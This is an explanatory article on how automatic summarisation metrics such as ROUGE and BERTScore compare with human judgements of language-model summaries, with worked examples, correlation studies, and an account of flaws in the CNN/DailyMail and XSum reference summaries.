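# Automatic metrics and human preference in evaluating language-model summaries, and what the gap means for reward signals

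## How is a summary scored automatically?

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to produce a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Summaries can be extractive (copying wording from the source) or abstractive (rephrasing it), and language models can write both kinds. Grading summaries is difficult because a news article has many acceptable ones and nobody can list them all. People can judge a summary against its article, but that takes time and money, and a developer may want to compare dozens of versions of a model on thousands of articles.

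An automatic metric is a program that takes a summary and returns a number, as a cheap substitute for human judgment. The most common metrics measure how closely the summary resembles one that a person has already written for the same article. They have often scored language models' summaries below summaries that readers like less. This makes rankings based on the scores wrong, and it can also make models worse, because developers train and select models to raise these scores.

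The earlier summary comes from a dataset. For each article, the dataset stores a reference summary, which researchers treat as the correct answer. Two news datasets have been standard since the late 2010s. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from the two news sites with bullet-point summaries written by people. XSum pairs each BBC article with one sentence that says what it is about.

A metric that compares a summary with a reference summary is a reference-based metric. A reference-free metric uses only the article and the summary.

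### Counting shared words

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of reference-based metrics that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. The metrics count the words, or sequences of words, that a summary shares with a reference summary.

Write $x$ for the reference summary and $y$ for the summary under test. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, so "old car parts" contains three 1-grams and two 2-grams ("old car" and "car parts"). Let $c_x(g)$ and $c_y(g)$ be the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in each text. The overlap is

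$$O_n = \sum_g \min\big(c_x(g),\, c_y(g)\big).$$

Taking the minimum means that a repeated word counts only as often as the reference contains it. With $|x|_n$ and $|y|_n$ for the total number of n-grams in each text, precision, recall and F1 are

$$P_n = \frac{O_n}{|y|_n}, \qquad R_n = \frac{O_n}{|x|_n}, \qquad F1_n = \frac{2P_nR_n}{P_n+R_n} = \frac{2\,O_n}{|x|_n+|y|_n}.$$

Precision falls when the summary contains words that aren't in the reference, and recall falls when it omits words that the reference contains. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. ROUGE-1 uses single words ($n=1$) and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words ($n=2$). Shuffling the words of a summary leaves its ROUGE-1 unchanged but usually lowers its ROUGE-2 sharply.

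ROUGE-L replaces the overlap with the length of the longest common subsequence, $LCS(x,y)$: the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Then

$$P_L = \frac{LCS(x,y)}{|y|_1}, \qquad R_L = \frac{LCS(x,y)}{|x|_1},$$

and F1 follows as before.

The ROUGE formulas do not use the article being summarized. Adding a true detail that the reference omits lowers precision as much as adding an invented detail of the same length. ROUGE therefore cannot directly measure faithfulness, which is whether the article supports everything in the summary.

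### One article, four summaries

An example in the appendix of OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the arithmetic. It includes part of a Daily Mail article, several summaries of it, and the score out of 7 that a labeler (a person paid to judge summaries) gave each one. The article reports that TransIP, a Dutch technology firm, hired two pole-dancing robots to draw people to an event in Shoreditch, London. The reference summary covers only the robots' construction, from old car parts with CCTV cameras for heads, and their origin in a show by the artist Giles Walker. It doesn't mention the firm or the event.

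One competing summary came from a 6.7-billion-parameter language model the team had trained to imitate the CNN/DailyMail references. If we ignore case and punctuation and count "£2,500" as one word, this summary has 26 words and the reference has 25. Both contain "robots", the six words "made out of old car parts", and the nine words "originally created by Walker for a show called peepshow", although the reference also has "artist Giles" in the middle of the nine. These 16 shared words give a precision of 16/26, a recall of 16/25 and a ROUGE-1 F1 of 32/51, or 0.63.

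Another summary came from lead-3, a baseline that takes the article's first three sentences. These total 54 words, six of which match the reference: "robots", "of", "have", "as", "for" and "a". All but "robots" would appear in almost any English text of that length. F1 is 12/79, or 0.15.

The labeler gave the trained model's summary 4 out of 7 and lead-3 7 out of 7. The table also includes the reference itself and a summary from T5, a Google language model. It treats each summary as one continuous sequence of words.

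| Summary | Words | Shared with reference | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | Labeler's overall mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summary | 25 | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3/7 |
| Model trained on CNN/DailyMail | 26 | 16 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 4/7 |
| T5 | 60 | 14 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 7/7 |
| Lead-3 | 54 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 7/7 |

The trained model's summary scores much lower on ROUGE-L than on ROUGE-1 because it gives the two facts in the opposite order from the reference, so the longest common subsequence can include only one of them. The order has little to do with why the labeler marked the summary down. The labeler gave it 7 for accuracy, 7 for coherence and 4 for coverage, and gave the reference 3 for coverage. The model had apparently learned to include the kind of content found in references, and the labeler thought that content was a poor choice in both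 texts.

This example comes from one article and one labeler, so it can't show how common the problem is. Lead-3 is also twice as long as the trained model's summary, which gives it more room to cover the story. For the next article in the same appendix, about a toddler whose family had to leave a plane, the trained model instead scored higher, with 7 to lead-3's 6.

Small decisions about how to count words also change the scores. Many ROUGE programs offer stemming, which cuts words back to a common stem. With stemming on, "shows" in lead-3 matches "show" in the reference, and the F1 rises from 0.15 to 0.18. A program that splits "£2,500" at the comma lowers the trained model's score from 0.63 to 0.62. These changes are smaller than the gaps in this table, but they can be as large as the differences that research papers report between rival systems. Grusky (2023) reviewed more than two thousand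 publications that use ROUGE and found that they routinely omit the settings, which makes most of the reported scores impossible to reproduce. Grusky also found that thousands of papers relied on software with defects that give wrong scores.

None of this has replaced ROUGE. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) described it as still the default metric for summarisation. *References Matter* (2025) found that reference-based metrics are widely popular because they are simple, need little computing power, adapt fairly easily to other languages and are reproducible. Grusky's review suggests that they are reproducible more in principle than in practice.

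### Replacing exact matches with learned similarity

ROUGE gives no credit for synonyms. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the weakness of word matching with the reference "people like foreign cars". The sentence "people like visiting places abroad" shares two words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.44. "Consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same as the reference but shares only one word, so it gets 0.25.

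Their metric, BERTScore, uses BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. For every word of the reference, BERTScore finds the word of the summary with the most similar vector, and it averages those similarities to get recall:

$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_j$ are the vectors for the words of the reference and the summary, scaled to length 1. Precision is the same calculation with the summary and reference swapped. The method resembles ROUGE-1 but uses a degree of similarity instead of a yes-or-no match. *BLEURT* (2020) also starts from BERT but trains it on human ratings of texts, so that the network itself learns to score a candidate against its reference.

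Both metrics still need a reference, so they can fix only some scoring errors. Lead-3 scored low in the robots example mainly because it reports different facts from the reference, and accepting synonyms can't make a sentence about an event in Shoreditch match one about car parts. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on machine translation and image captioning, using the outputs of 363 systems. A translation has to express the same content as its reference, but two good summaries of one article may include different facts, so success on translation is weak evidence that a metric works for summaries.

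Reference-free metrics score a summary without a human-written reference. Fabbri and colleagues included three in their study. SummaQA hides names in the article's sentences and checks whether a question-answering model can recover them from the summary. BLANC measures how much better a language model does a task on the article's text when it also has the summary. SUPERT picks important sentences from the article and uses them as a stand-in reference. A more recent option is the LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt to rate or compare outputs.

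### How people judge summaries

Researchers collect human opinion in two main forms. On a rating scale, a judge gives each summary a mark, usually several marks for separate qualities. Fabbri and colleagues took 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and had three experts and five crowd workers mark each summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- coherence, or how well the sentences build on one another;
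- consistency, which is their name for faithfulness;
- fluency, the quality of individual sentences;
- relevance, the selection of important content.

Stiennon and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Their instructions defined some of the scores. An overall score of 4 meant the summary was acceptable but had a lot of room for improvement, and a summary with any statement unsupported by the source, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy.

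The other form is the paired choice, in which a judge reads two summaries of the same text and picks the better one. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers write down what they took each summary to mean before reading the original text. This brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knew the text would not notice. The labelers then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

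Ratings make it easy to average scores across articles and to examine why a summary failed. With a paired choice, the judge doesn't have to decide what a 5 means, which helps when two summaries are close. But a paired choice only ranks the two summaries, so one wins even when both are bad.

### Testing a metric against people

With human judgements in hand, a researcher can check a metric at the level of whole systems or of single summaries.

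System-level correlation is about whole systems. The researcher runs each system on the same articles, averages its metric scores, averages its human ratings, and compares the two resulting rankings. A common measure of the match is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of systems. The pair is concordant if the metric and the people put the same system ahead, and discordant if they put different ones ahead. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

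$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value around 0. Three systems from the study by Fabbri and colleagues serve as an example: lead-3, T5, and Bottom-Up, a 2018 system that first selects which parts of the article it may copy.

| System | Average ROUGE-1 | Average coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 0.399 | 4.16 |
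| Bottom-Up | 0.412 | 2.73 |
| T5 | 0.448 | 4.00 |

Three systems make three pairs. T5 beats Bottom-Up on both ROUGE-1 and coherence, so that pair is concordant. Bottom-Up and T5 each have a higher ROUGE-1 than lead-3 but lower coherence, so those two pairs are discordant. Tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. The two discordant pairs count equally, although Bottom-Up is 1.43 points below lead-3 in coherence and T5 is only 0.16 below, a gap that could easily be noise.

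These three systems illustrate the method but are not a representative sample. The experts rated seventeen systems, including lead-3, which makes 136 pairs. Across all of them, ROUGE-1 and coherence correlate positively. The share of pairs in the same order under the metric and the human ratings is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.5 means that three pairs of systems out of four are in the same order.

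Pairwise agreement tests a metric on individual summaries. It is the percentage of pairs for which the metric and a person choose the same summary. Random choice would give 50%, so 60% is a modest result, equivalent to a tau of 0.2 over the same pairs. Stiennon and colleagues left out pairs on which the person expressed no preference. When they compared metrics, they drew both summaries in each pair from one model at the same settings, so that a metric could not do well merely by favouring the stronger model's output.

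A metric can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If its errors on single summaries are large but random, averaging over a thousand articles would cancel most of them, and the metric could rank systems correctly even if its pairwise agreement stayed near chance. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as higher scores for every summary that selects the same facts as the reference.

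### Measuring a model and steering it

Developers use scores to measure finished models, but also to train a model or select among its outputs. A score used in training or selection is called a reward signal, and developers try to make it as high as possible. The model whose outputs they are optimising is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a summary, receives a reward, and is adjusted slightly to make high-reward summaries more likely. The reward can come from ROUGE or from a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to predict which output people prefer.

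Best-of-N is a simpler way to steer a model and needs no further training. The developer draws N outputs from the model for the same input, scores them and keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every reward would not change which output is kept. If the three machine-made summaries of the robots article had all come from one model, best-of-3 with ROUGE-1 as the reward would have kept the summary that the labeler marked 4 and discarded the two marked 7.

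Stiennon and colleagues give a formula for how far best-of-N moves the output away from what the model would ordinarily write. They measure the distance as KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero when the two are identical:

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 8 this is 1.2, for N = 64 it is 3.2, and for N = 512 it is 5.2. Beyond the first few draws, each doubling of N adds only about 0.7, so best-of-N optimises mildly and soon needs a lot of compute to go further. The authors ran it with as many as 2,048 draws to compare ROUGE with their reward models.

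The choice of reward also determines which texts can be used for training. ROUGE needs a reference summary, so it can guide a model only on articles that have one. A reward model like the one Stiennon and colleagues built needs only the source text and the summary being scored, so they could run reinforcement learning on about 288,000 Reddit posts, more than half of which had no summary that met their standards for a reference.

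A metric needs to be more accurate when it is used to steer a model's output than when it is used only to measure quality. Random errors largely cancel in an average over many articles, but best-of-N selects the candidate summary with the highest score, which is disproportionately likely to be one that the metric overrates. Drawing more candidates increases the chance of selecting a summary because of an error in its score.

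## How far do the metrics and human readers disagree?

Researchers have doubted ROUGE for a long time. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of tests of automatic metrics against human judgement, cites a 2008 study in which Liu and Liu found that ROUGE correlated poorly with people's evaluations of meeting summaries. Until about 2022, though, researchers usually saw ROUGE as noisy rather than wrong. Papers often quote its scores in points, or hundredths, so 0.41 becomes 41. A one-point gap between two systems might mean nothing, but researchers thought they could trust a gap of about five.

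### The evidence from older systems

SummEval, by Fabbri and colleagues, is the main evidence on how the metrics performed on systems from 2017 to 2019. It compared 14 metrics with human ratings of summaries from sixteen models released in those years and the lead-3 baseline. Expert and crowd-worker ratings were uncorrelated, so the team tested the metrics against the expert ratings alone. The reference-based metrics used 11 reference summaries per article, one from the dataset and ten that crowd workers wrote later.

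The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking. METEOR counts matching words, including synonyms and words with the same stem, and CHRF counts shared sequences of characters. Extractive density, in the last row, ignores the references and measures the length of the passages a summary copies from the article.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
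|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| CHRF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Extractive density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

These are weak results for scores used to decide which systems were the state of the art. ROUGE-L's tau of 0.24 on relevance means that it ranked 84 of the 136 pairs of systems in the same order as the experts and 52 in the opposite order. CHRF, the best metric on relevance, still reversed 28 pairs.

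The higher figures for consistency are probably due largely to copying. Extractive density correlates with consistency better than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 does, even though it doesn't use a reference summary. A model that copies whole sentences from the article rarely states anything false, and its summaries also tend to share long runs of words with a reference that follows the article's wording. Fabbri and colleagues suggested a similar explanation, since most of the models they tested rephrased very little. If that's right, there is no reason to expect the correlation with consistency to hold for models that rephrase more.

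Even so, the experts gave their best marks on most dimensions to Pegasus, BART and T5, three large models trained on huge quantities of general text before they learned to summarise, and most metrics also gave their highest scores to large models of this kind. A developer who picked a system from the top of the ROUGE table would usually have chosen a good one. But nearly every system in the pool had been trained on CNN/DailyMail's references, so the study could not show how the metrics would score a good summariser that had never learned to imitate those references.

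### GPT-3 against a fine-tuned model

By 2022, OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 further to follow written instructions (instruction tuning), and the resulting model could summarise an article on request. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared it with BRIO, then one of the best summarisers fine-tuned, or trained further, on a dataset's articles and references.

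For the human study, the team took 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles, all from 2022, and had three annotators compare the summaries of each article. The comparison included a third system, so the shares below don't add up to 100%. The team computed the metric scores on the standard test sets, which include reference summaries.

| | GPT-3 | BRIO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best, CNN articles from 2022 | 58% | 36% |
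| Chosen as best, BBC articles from 2022 | 57% | 20% |
| ROUGE-L on XSum's test set | 20.6 | 41.0 |

BRIO scores 20.4 points higher than GPT-3 on ROUGE-L, a gap four times the size that researchers thought they could trust. Yet on the BBC articles, readers preferred GPT-3 almost three times as often as BRIO.

This comparison has a weakness, which is that no annotator chose between the summaries that scored 20.6 and 41.0, because those were of different, older BBC articles. In principle, both results could be right. BRIO had trained on articles from the same collection as XSum's test set, and it may have summarized those better than articles about the people and events of 2022. Some drop in quality is plausible, but it would resolve the contradiction only if BRIO were clearly better than GPT-3 on one batch of BBC articles and clearly worse on another. A simpler explanation is that BRIO had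 learned what an XSum reference looks like and GPT-3 had not. Deciding between these explanations requires human ratings of summaries of the benchmark articles.

### Ratings on the benchmark articles

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) reports human ratings of summaries of 200 news articles, 100 each from the validation sets of CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The study tested ten large language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and Tsinghua University five-shot, with five example articles and their reference summaries in the prompt. It also tested the six OpenAI models zero-shot, with only an instruction. Two fine-tuned models, BRIO and Pegasus, brought the total to 18 model settings. Three crowd workers rated each summary, marking faithfulness as yes or no and scoring coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

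The ratings largely settle the doubt about Goyal, Li and Durrett's comparison. On XSum, which BRIO was trained on, readers rated summaries from the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 faithful 97% of the time, against 58% for BRIO, even though GPT-3 was given no examples. GPT-3 also scored higher for relevance, 4.28 to 3.89. BRIO scored higher for coherence, 4.68 to 4.41, so it is too simple to say that readers prefer GPT-3 on XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3 led on all three qualities, by smaller margins.

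The team then computed system-level correlations for several metrics. These are the Kendall's tau values for the reference-based metrics. BARTScore, which is not in the earlier tables, uses the language model BART to estimate how likely one text is given another.

| Dataset and quality | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, faithfulness | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
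| CNN/DailyMail, coherence | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| CNN/DailyMail, relevance | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| XSum, faithfulness | −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| XSum, coherence | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| XSum, relevance | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

On XSum, ROUGE-L ranks about 85% of system pairs correctly for coherence but only about 37% for faithfulness, which is worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reference summaries, which annotators found reasonably coherent but mostly unfaithful. A metric that rewards similarity to these references therefore rewards their unfaithfulness as well as their coherence.

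Learned similarity made little difference here. BERTScore's column is almost identical to ROUGE-L's, even though BERTScore was designed to recognise paraphrases. BLEURT did better on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, its correlation with faithfulness was close to zero instead of clearly negative, but a developer still couldn't use it to find the more faithful system.

### What a correlation of 0.72 can hide

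ROUGE looks much better on CNN/DailyMail, where Zhang and colleagues concluded that reference-based metrics still give useful signals about relevance. They described their correlations as comparable to those in SummEval, but for ROUGE-L and relevance theirs was 0.72 and SummEval's was 0.24. No metric in SummEval exceeded 0.59. SummEval used 11 references per article, and extra references normally help a metric, so the higher figure needs some other explanation.

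One possible explanation is the mix of systems. The pool included three zero-shot versions of GPT-3 without instruction tuning, which often failed to follow the instruction to summarise. One example output adds an irrelevant question after its summary. For relevance, the three scored 1.84, 1.93 and 3.50, while the other 15 settings all scored between 3.85 and 4.60. Almost any metric can distinguish a summary from text that barely attempts one, and tau gives these easy comparisons the same weight as hard ones.

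A rough calculation shows how much the three weak models could have inflated ROUGE-L's correlation. Eighteen settings make 153 pairs, 48 of which include at least one weak model. A metric that ordered all 48 correctly and did no better than chance on the other 105 would have a tau of 48/153, or 0.31, which is already higher than ROUGE-L's in SummEval. To reach 0.72 overall, it would need a tau of about 0.59 on the other 105 pairs. The weak models could therefore have raised ROUGE-L's correlation noticeably, but ROUGE-L must also have ordered many of the competent systems correctly.

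The weak models may have had the opposite effect on XSum. Two of them produced faithful summaries 77% and 80% of the time, well above the rates for BRIO and Pegasus, but annotators gave them low marks for coherence. If they scored near the bottom on ROUGE-L, as seems likely, they raised its correlation with coherence and lowered its correlation with faithfulness.

A second problem matters more to anyone choosing between models. When Zhang and colleagues plotted ROUGE-L against relevance, it still ranked the fine-tuned models above the large language models. This mistake barely lowers tau. On CNN/DailyMail, BRIO scored 4.40 for relevance and Pegasus 4.38, and only five of the language-model settings scored higher. A metric that wrongly placed both fine-tuned models above all five would get 10 of 153 pairs wrong, but its tau would still be 0.87 if it ordered every other pair correctly. Despite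 that high tau, it would mislead developers deciding whether to replace their fine-tuned summariser with a prompted one, as many were in 2022.

Among the language models, ROUGE-L did rather well. Zhang and colleagues found that when two of them differed by more than 0.05, or five points, the higher-scoring one usually had better human ratings. So the old rule of thumb still seems to hold for comparisons between similar systems on CNN/DailyMail. It fails when one system has learned to imitate the references and the other hasn't, because part of the difference in scores then comes from that training.

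### The call to abandon ROUGE

*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) tested later models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on five tasks: summarising single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogues and computer code, and summarising across languages. The team built 50 items for each task from material newer than the models' training data, and two graduate students compared pairs of summaries. They preferred the language models' summaries to those of fine-tuned models on every task, and also to the human-written references.

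Pu and colleagues argued that researchers should drop ROUGE. They also looked at 100 recent summarisation papers and found that about 70 mainly proposed a new method and tested it on standard datasets, work they considered no longer meaningful. Their study compared summaries and doesn't report how ROUGE ranked the systems. The results still bear on ROUGE, because a reference gets a perfect score against itself. If readers prefer a model's summary to the reference, their ranking of the two is the opposite of ROUGE's. Two annotators per task and 50 items are few for such a broad conclusion, and most researchers kept the metric. *References Matter* found ROUGE in 79% of the summarisation papers that three conferences published in 2023 and 2024.

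Readers and metrics sometimes agree. *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024) used scientific papers for which several people had written summaries. It took one human summary as the reference and treated another as if a system had produced it. Over 1,060 samples, summaries from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, a small open model from Meta, scored higher than the second human summary on reference-based metrics. In a blind test on 30 samples, evaluators gave the language models 83% of their votes for best summary. Each vote was between two model summaries and one human summary, so random voting would have given the models 67%. The readers' preference was therefore milder than the 83% figure may suggest, but it agreed with the metrics. Unlike the news comparisons in which ROUGE went wrong, this one did not pit the language models against a system fine-tuned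 to imitate the references.

### Where word overlap still tracks quality

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison. It tested 14 metrics against existing human ratings on six datasets and new ratings of 180 patent summaries. The abstract reports that metrics based on word overlap, such as ROUGE and BLEU, correlate weakly or negatively with human judgement. BLEU, an older metric from machine translation, measures the share of a text's word sequences that also appear in a reference text. In the full results, ROUGE and BLEU perform quite differently.

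| Summaries of | ROUGE-L and accuracy | ROUGE-L and coverage | BLEU and accuracy | BLEU and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail news (SummEval) | 0.55* | 0.32 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| CNN/DailyMail news (one model) | 0.30* | – | 0.07 | – |
| XSum news (one model) | −0.02 | – | −0.11* | – |
| Reddit posts | 0.24* | 0.28* | −0.02* | −0.12* |
| Scientific papers | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.61* | −0.06 |
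| Government reports | −0.06 | 0.55* | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Patents | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.80 | −0.74 |

All the significant negative correlations are for BLEU. ROUGE-L is modestly useful for judging the accuracy of CNN/DailyMail summaries and the coverage of government report summaries, but useless for judging accuracy on XSum, much as the earlier studies would suggest. In the two rows with only one model, the correlation must be calculated across individual summaries. A tau of 0.30 there means ROUGE-L and the annotators rank about 65% of summary pairs the same way.

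Nguyen and colleagues see patents as a real exception. ROUGE-1 correlated with accuracy at a tau of 0.80, and they argue that exact wording matters in a legal text because a synonym can change what an inventor has claimed. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the patent summaries came from only six models and the correlation is not statistically significant.

It is also unclear how far these numbers apply to ROUGE as most researchers use it. The paper concentrates on evaluation without references, describes no reference summaries for the patents, and attributes three models' high ROUGE scores to copying from the source. If ROUGE was measuring overlap with the source document there, the correlation reflects how much the models copied. The SummEval row raises a similar question, because Fabbri and colleagues got 0.15 for ROUGE-L and consistency, while Nguyen and colleagues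 got 0.55 from the same collection of ratings. *The illusion of a perfect metric* found similar inconsistency throughout the literature, where studies differ in their data, their correlation measures and the quality of their human judgements. A single tau for ROUGE is hard to interpret without those details.

The results also provide little evidence about recent models, although the paper presents them as a finding about summaries by large language models. Nearly all the rated summaries came from older systems. The only chat model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote some of the patent summaries.

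### Models from 2024 to 2026

*References Matter* gives more direct evidence on newer models. Three master's students rated one-sentence summaries that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, and small versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 wrote for 48 documents in 12 genres. Metric scores for individual summaries correlated weakly or not at all with the students' ratings, and the correlations were generally lower than for the older systems in SummEval. The team didn't compute a system-level correlation because they considered it meaningless with only four models.

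The averages suggest why the metrics had so little to work with:

| Model | ROUGE-1 (points) | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.07 |
| Claude 3.5 | 45.0 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 44.0 | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3 | 43.5 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.09 |

GPT-4o has the highest ROUGE-1 score and the lowest marks for coherence and relevance, but this means little because the four models score so closely. They are within 0.2 points of one another on relevance, whereas the systems in the 2024 benchmark ranged from 1.84 to 4.60 on CNN/DailyMail. Their ROUGE-1 scores differ by 3.5 points, less than the old five-point threshold. With no bad summariser in the pool, only close pairs remain, and these are harder for ROUGE to rank correctly. A low correlation in such a pool means that ROUGE is of little help in choosing between good models,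 which is the choice most developers now face, but it doesn't prove that ROUGE has become worse at identifying bad summaries.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), the newest human study, complicates the claim that readers prefer model summaries to human references. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, which were among the strongest models in early 2026. For each item, three crowd workers ranked five model summaries and a human reference without knowing which was which. The reference beat each model in 66% to 90% of comparisons. It scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 on a five-point scale, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence.

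Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured models because they asked for one overall preference, which lets smooth writing make up for missing content. That can't be the whole explanation, since their own win rates also come from overall rankings, though scoring each quality separately may have made their annotators more attentive to content. The material probably matters at least as much. Their five datasets include very long documents, scientific research rewritten for the public, groups of articles, multimodal material and European legal texts in 24 languages, but neither CNN/DailyMail nor XSum. Readers liked the reference summaries in these datasets, unlike those in the 2023 study, so ROUGE's assumption that a good summary resembles the reference is more reasonable here. This doesn't show that ROUGE would rank the five models in the readers' order.

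## What is wrong with the references in CNN/DailyMail and XSum?

Journalists wrote the references in both datasets for people looking at a news page. Researchers needed hundreds of thousands of article-summary pairs to train neural networks, far more than they could pay people to write, so they took summary-like text from news sites. Most of the references' faults come from separating this text from the rest of the page.

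### Bullet points from a reading test

CNN/DailyMail began as a reading test for neural networks. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) noticed that both news sites add a few bullet points to each article, and that these reword the story instead of copying its sentences. The team collected about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, published between 2007 and April 2015. They then hid one name at a time in the bullets to make roughly a million fill-in-the-blank questions that could be answered from the articles.

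A bullet can work as a question if it concerns something in the article, even if it doesn't summarise anything. The team discarded questions whose answers the article didn't contain.

Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, turned the reading test into a summarisation dataset. They wanted references of several sentences, which existing abstractive summarisation datasets lacked. They slightly modified the earlier team's script to restore all of each story's bullets in their original order, and treated each bullet as a sentence. This gave them 286,817 training pairs, 13,368 validation pairs and 11,487 test pairs. Training articles average 766 words and their references 53. Restoring every bullet also removed the earlier filter, which had caught some of the names missing from articles.

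The conversion causes two problems. Stiennon and colleagues point out that highlights are often meant for someone who has already seen the headline. A reference can therefore omit the main news, and the dataset doesn't include the headline that gave it. Bullets also don't have to connect with one another, so joining them may not produce a readable paragraph.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with both faults. The Daily Mail article is about a pink Hermès Birkin handbag, decorated with rubies, on sale for £140,000. According to the reference, a "rare tote" is too exclusive to get in a store, experts think it a very good investment, and Kim Kardashian and Victoria Beckham are fans of Hermès. The reference omits the price and the rubies. The brand appears only in the last sentence, which doesn't connect it to the tote. The same three lines would probably have made sense below a headline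 and a photograph of the bag.

The paper also gives three other summaries of this article, so we can work out how they would score against the reference. As in the robots example, the scores ignore case and punctuation.

| Summary of the handbag article | Words | Shared with reference | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without instruction tuning | 70 | 22 | 0.42 |
| Freelance writer | 52 | 16 | 0.37 |
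| GPT-3 with instruction tuning | 36 | 6 | 0.17 |

The highest-scoring summary is the worst of the three. It wrongly calls the bag the most expensive in the world and ends with a stray question about the article's main idea. Its score comes largely from two phrases it shares with the reference, almost certainly because both took them from the article. One is the claim that the bag can't "be brought in store", where "brought" is presumably a slip for "bought". A summariser that corrected the slip would lose a matching word. The instruction-tuned model named the bag, its price and its rubies, but almost none of that is in the reference. Zhang and colleagues chose this example to show a poor reference, so it isn't evidence of how often ROUGE goes this wrong.

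### A BBC article without its first sentence

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum to fix a different weakness. On CNN/DailyMail, a system could score well by copying sentences from the article, which made the dataset a poor test of rephrasing. Narayan and colleagues collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. BBC articles open with a sentence that introduces the story, and a script can find this sentence because the web page's code labels it. They removed it from each article and made it the reference for the remaining text.

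As intended, XSum's references reuse less of the article's wording than those in CNN/DailyMail. About 36% of the distinct words in XSum's references don't occur in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures are 83% and about 54%. Copying the start of the article gets a ROUGE-1 score of 40.7 on the Daily Mail and 29.2 on CNN, but only 16.3 on XSum.

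Narayan and colleagues took these figures as evidence of rephrasing. But a word can also be new because the journalist stated a fact that appears nowhere else in the article, and counting new words can't separate the two cases.

Such facts are likely to appear in an opening sentence because news writers put the most important information first. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) had people mark the most important sentences in 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Nearly 60% of the important information was in the first third of the text. XSum removes the first sentence from articles that follow this pattern. If that sentence introduces a person or a place, the rest of the article doesn't need to do so again.

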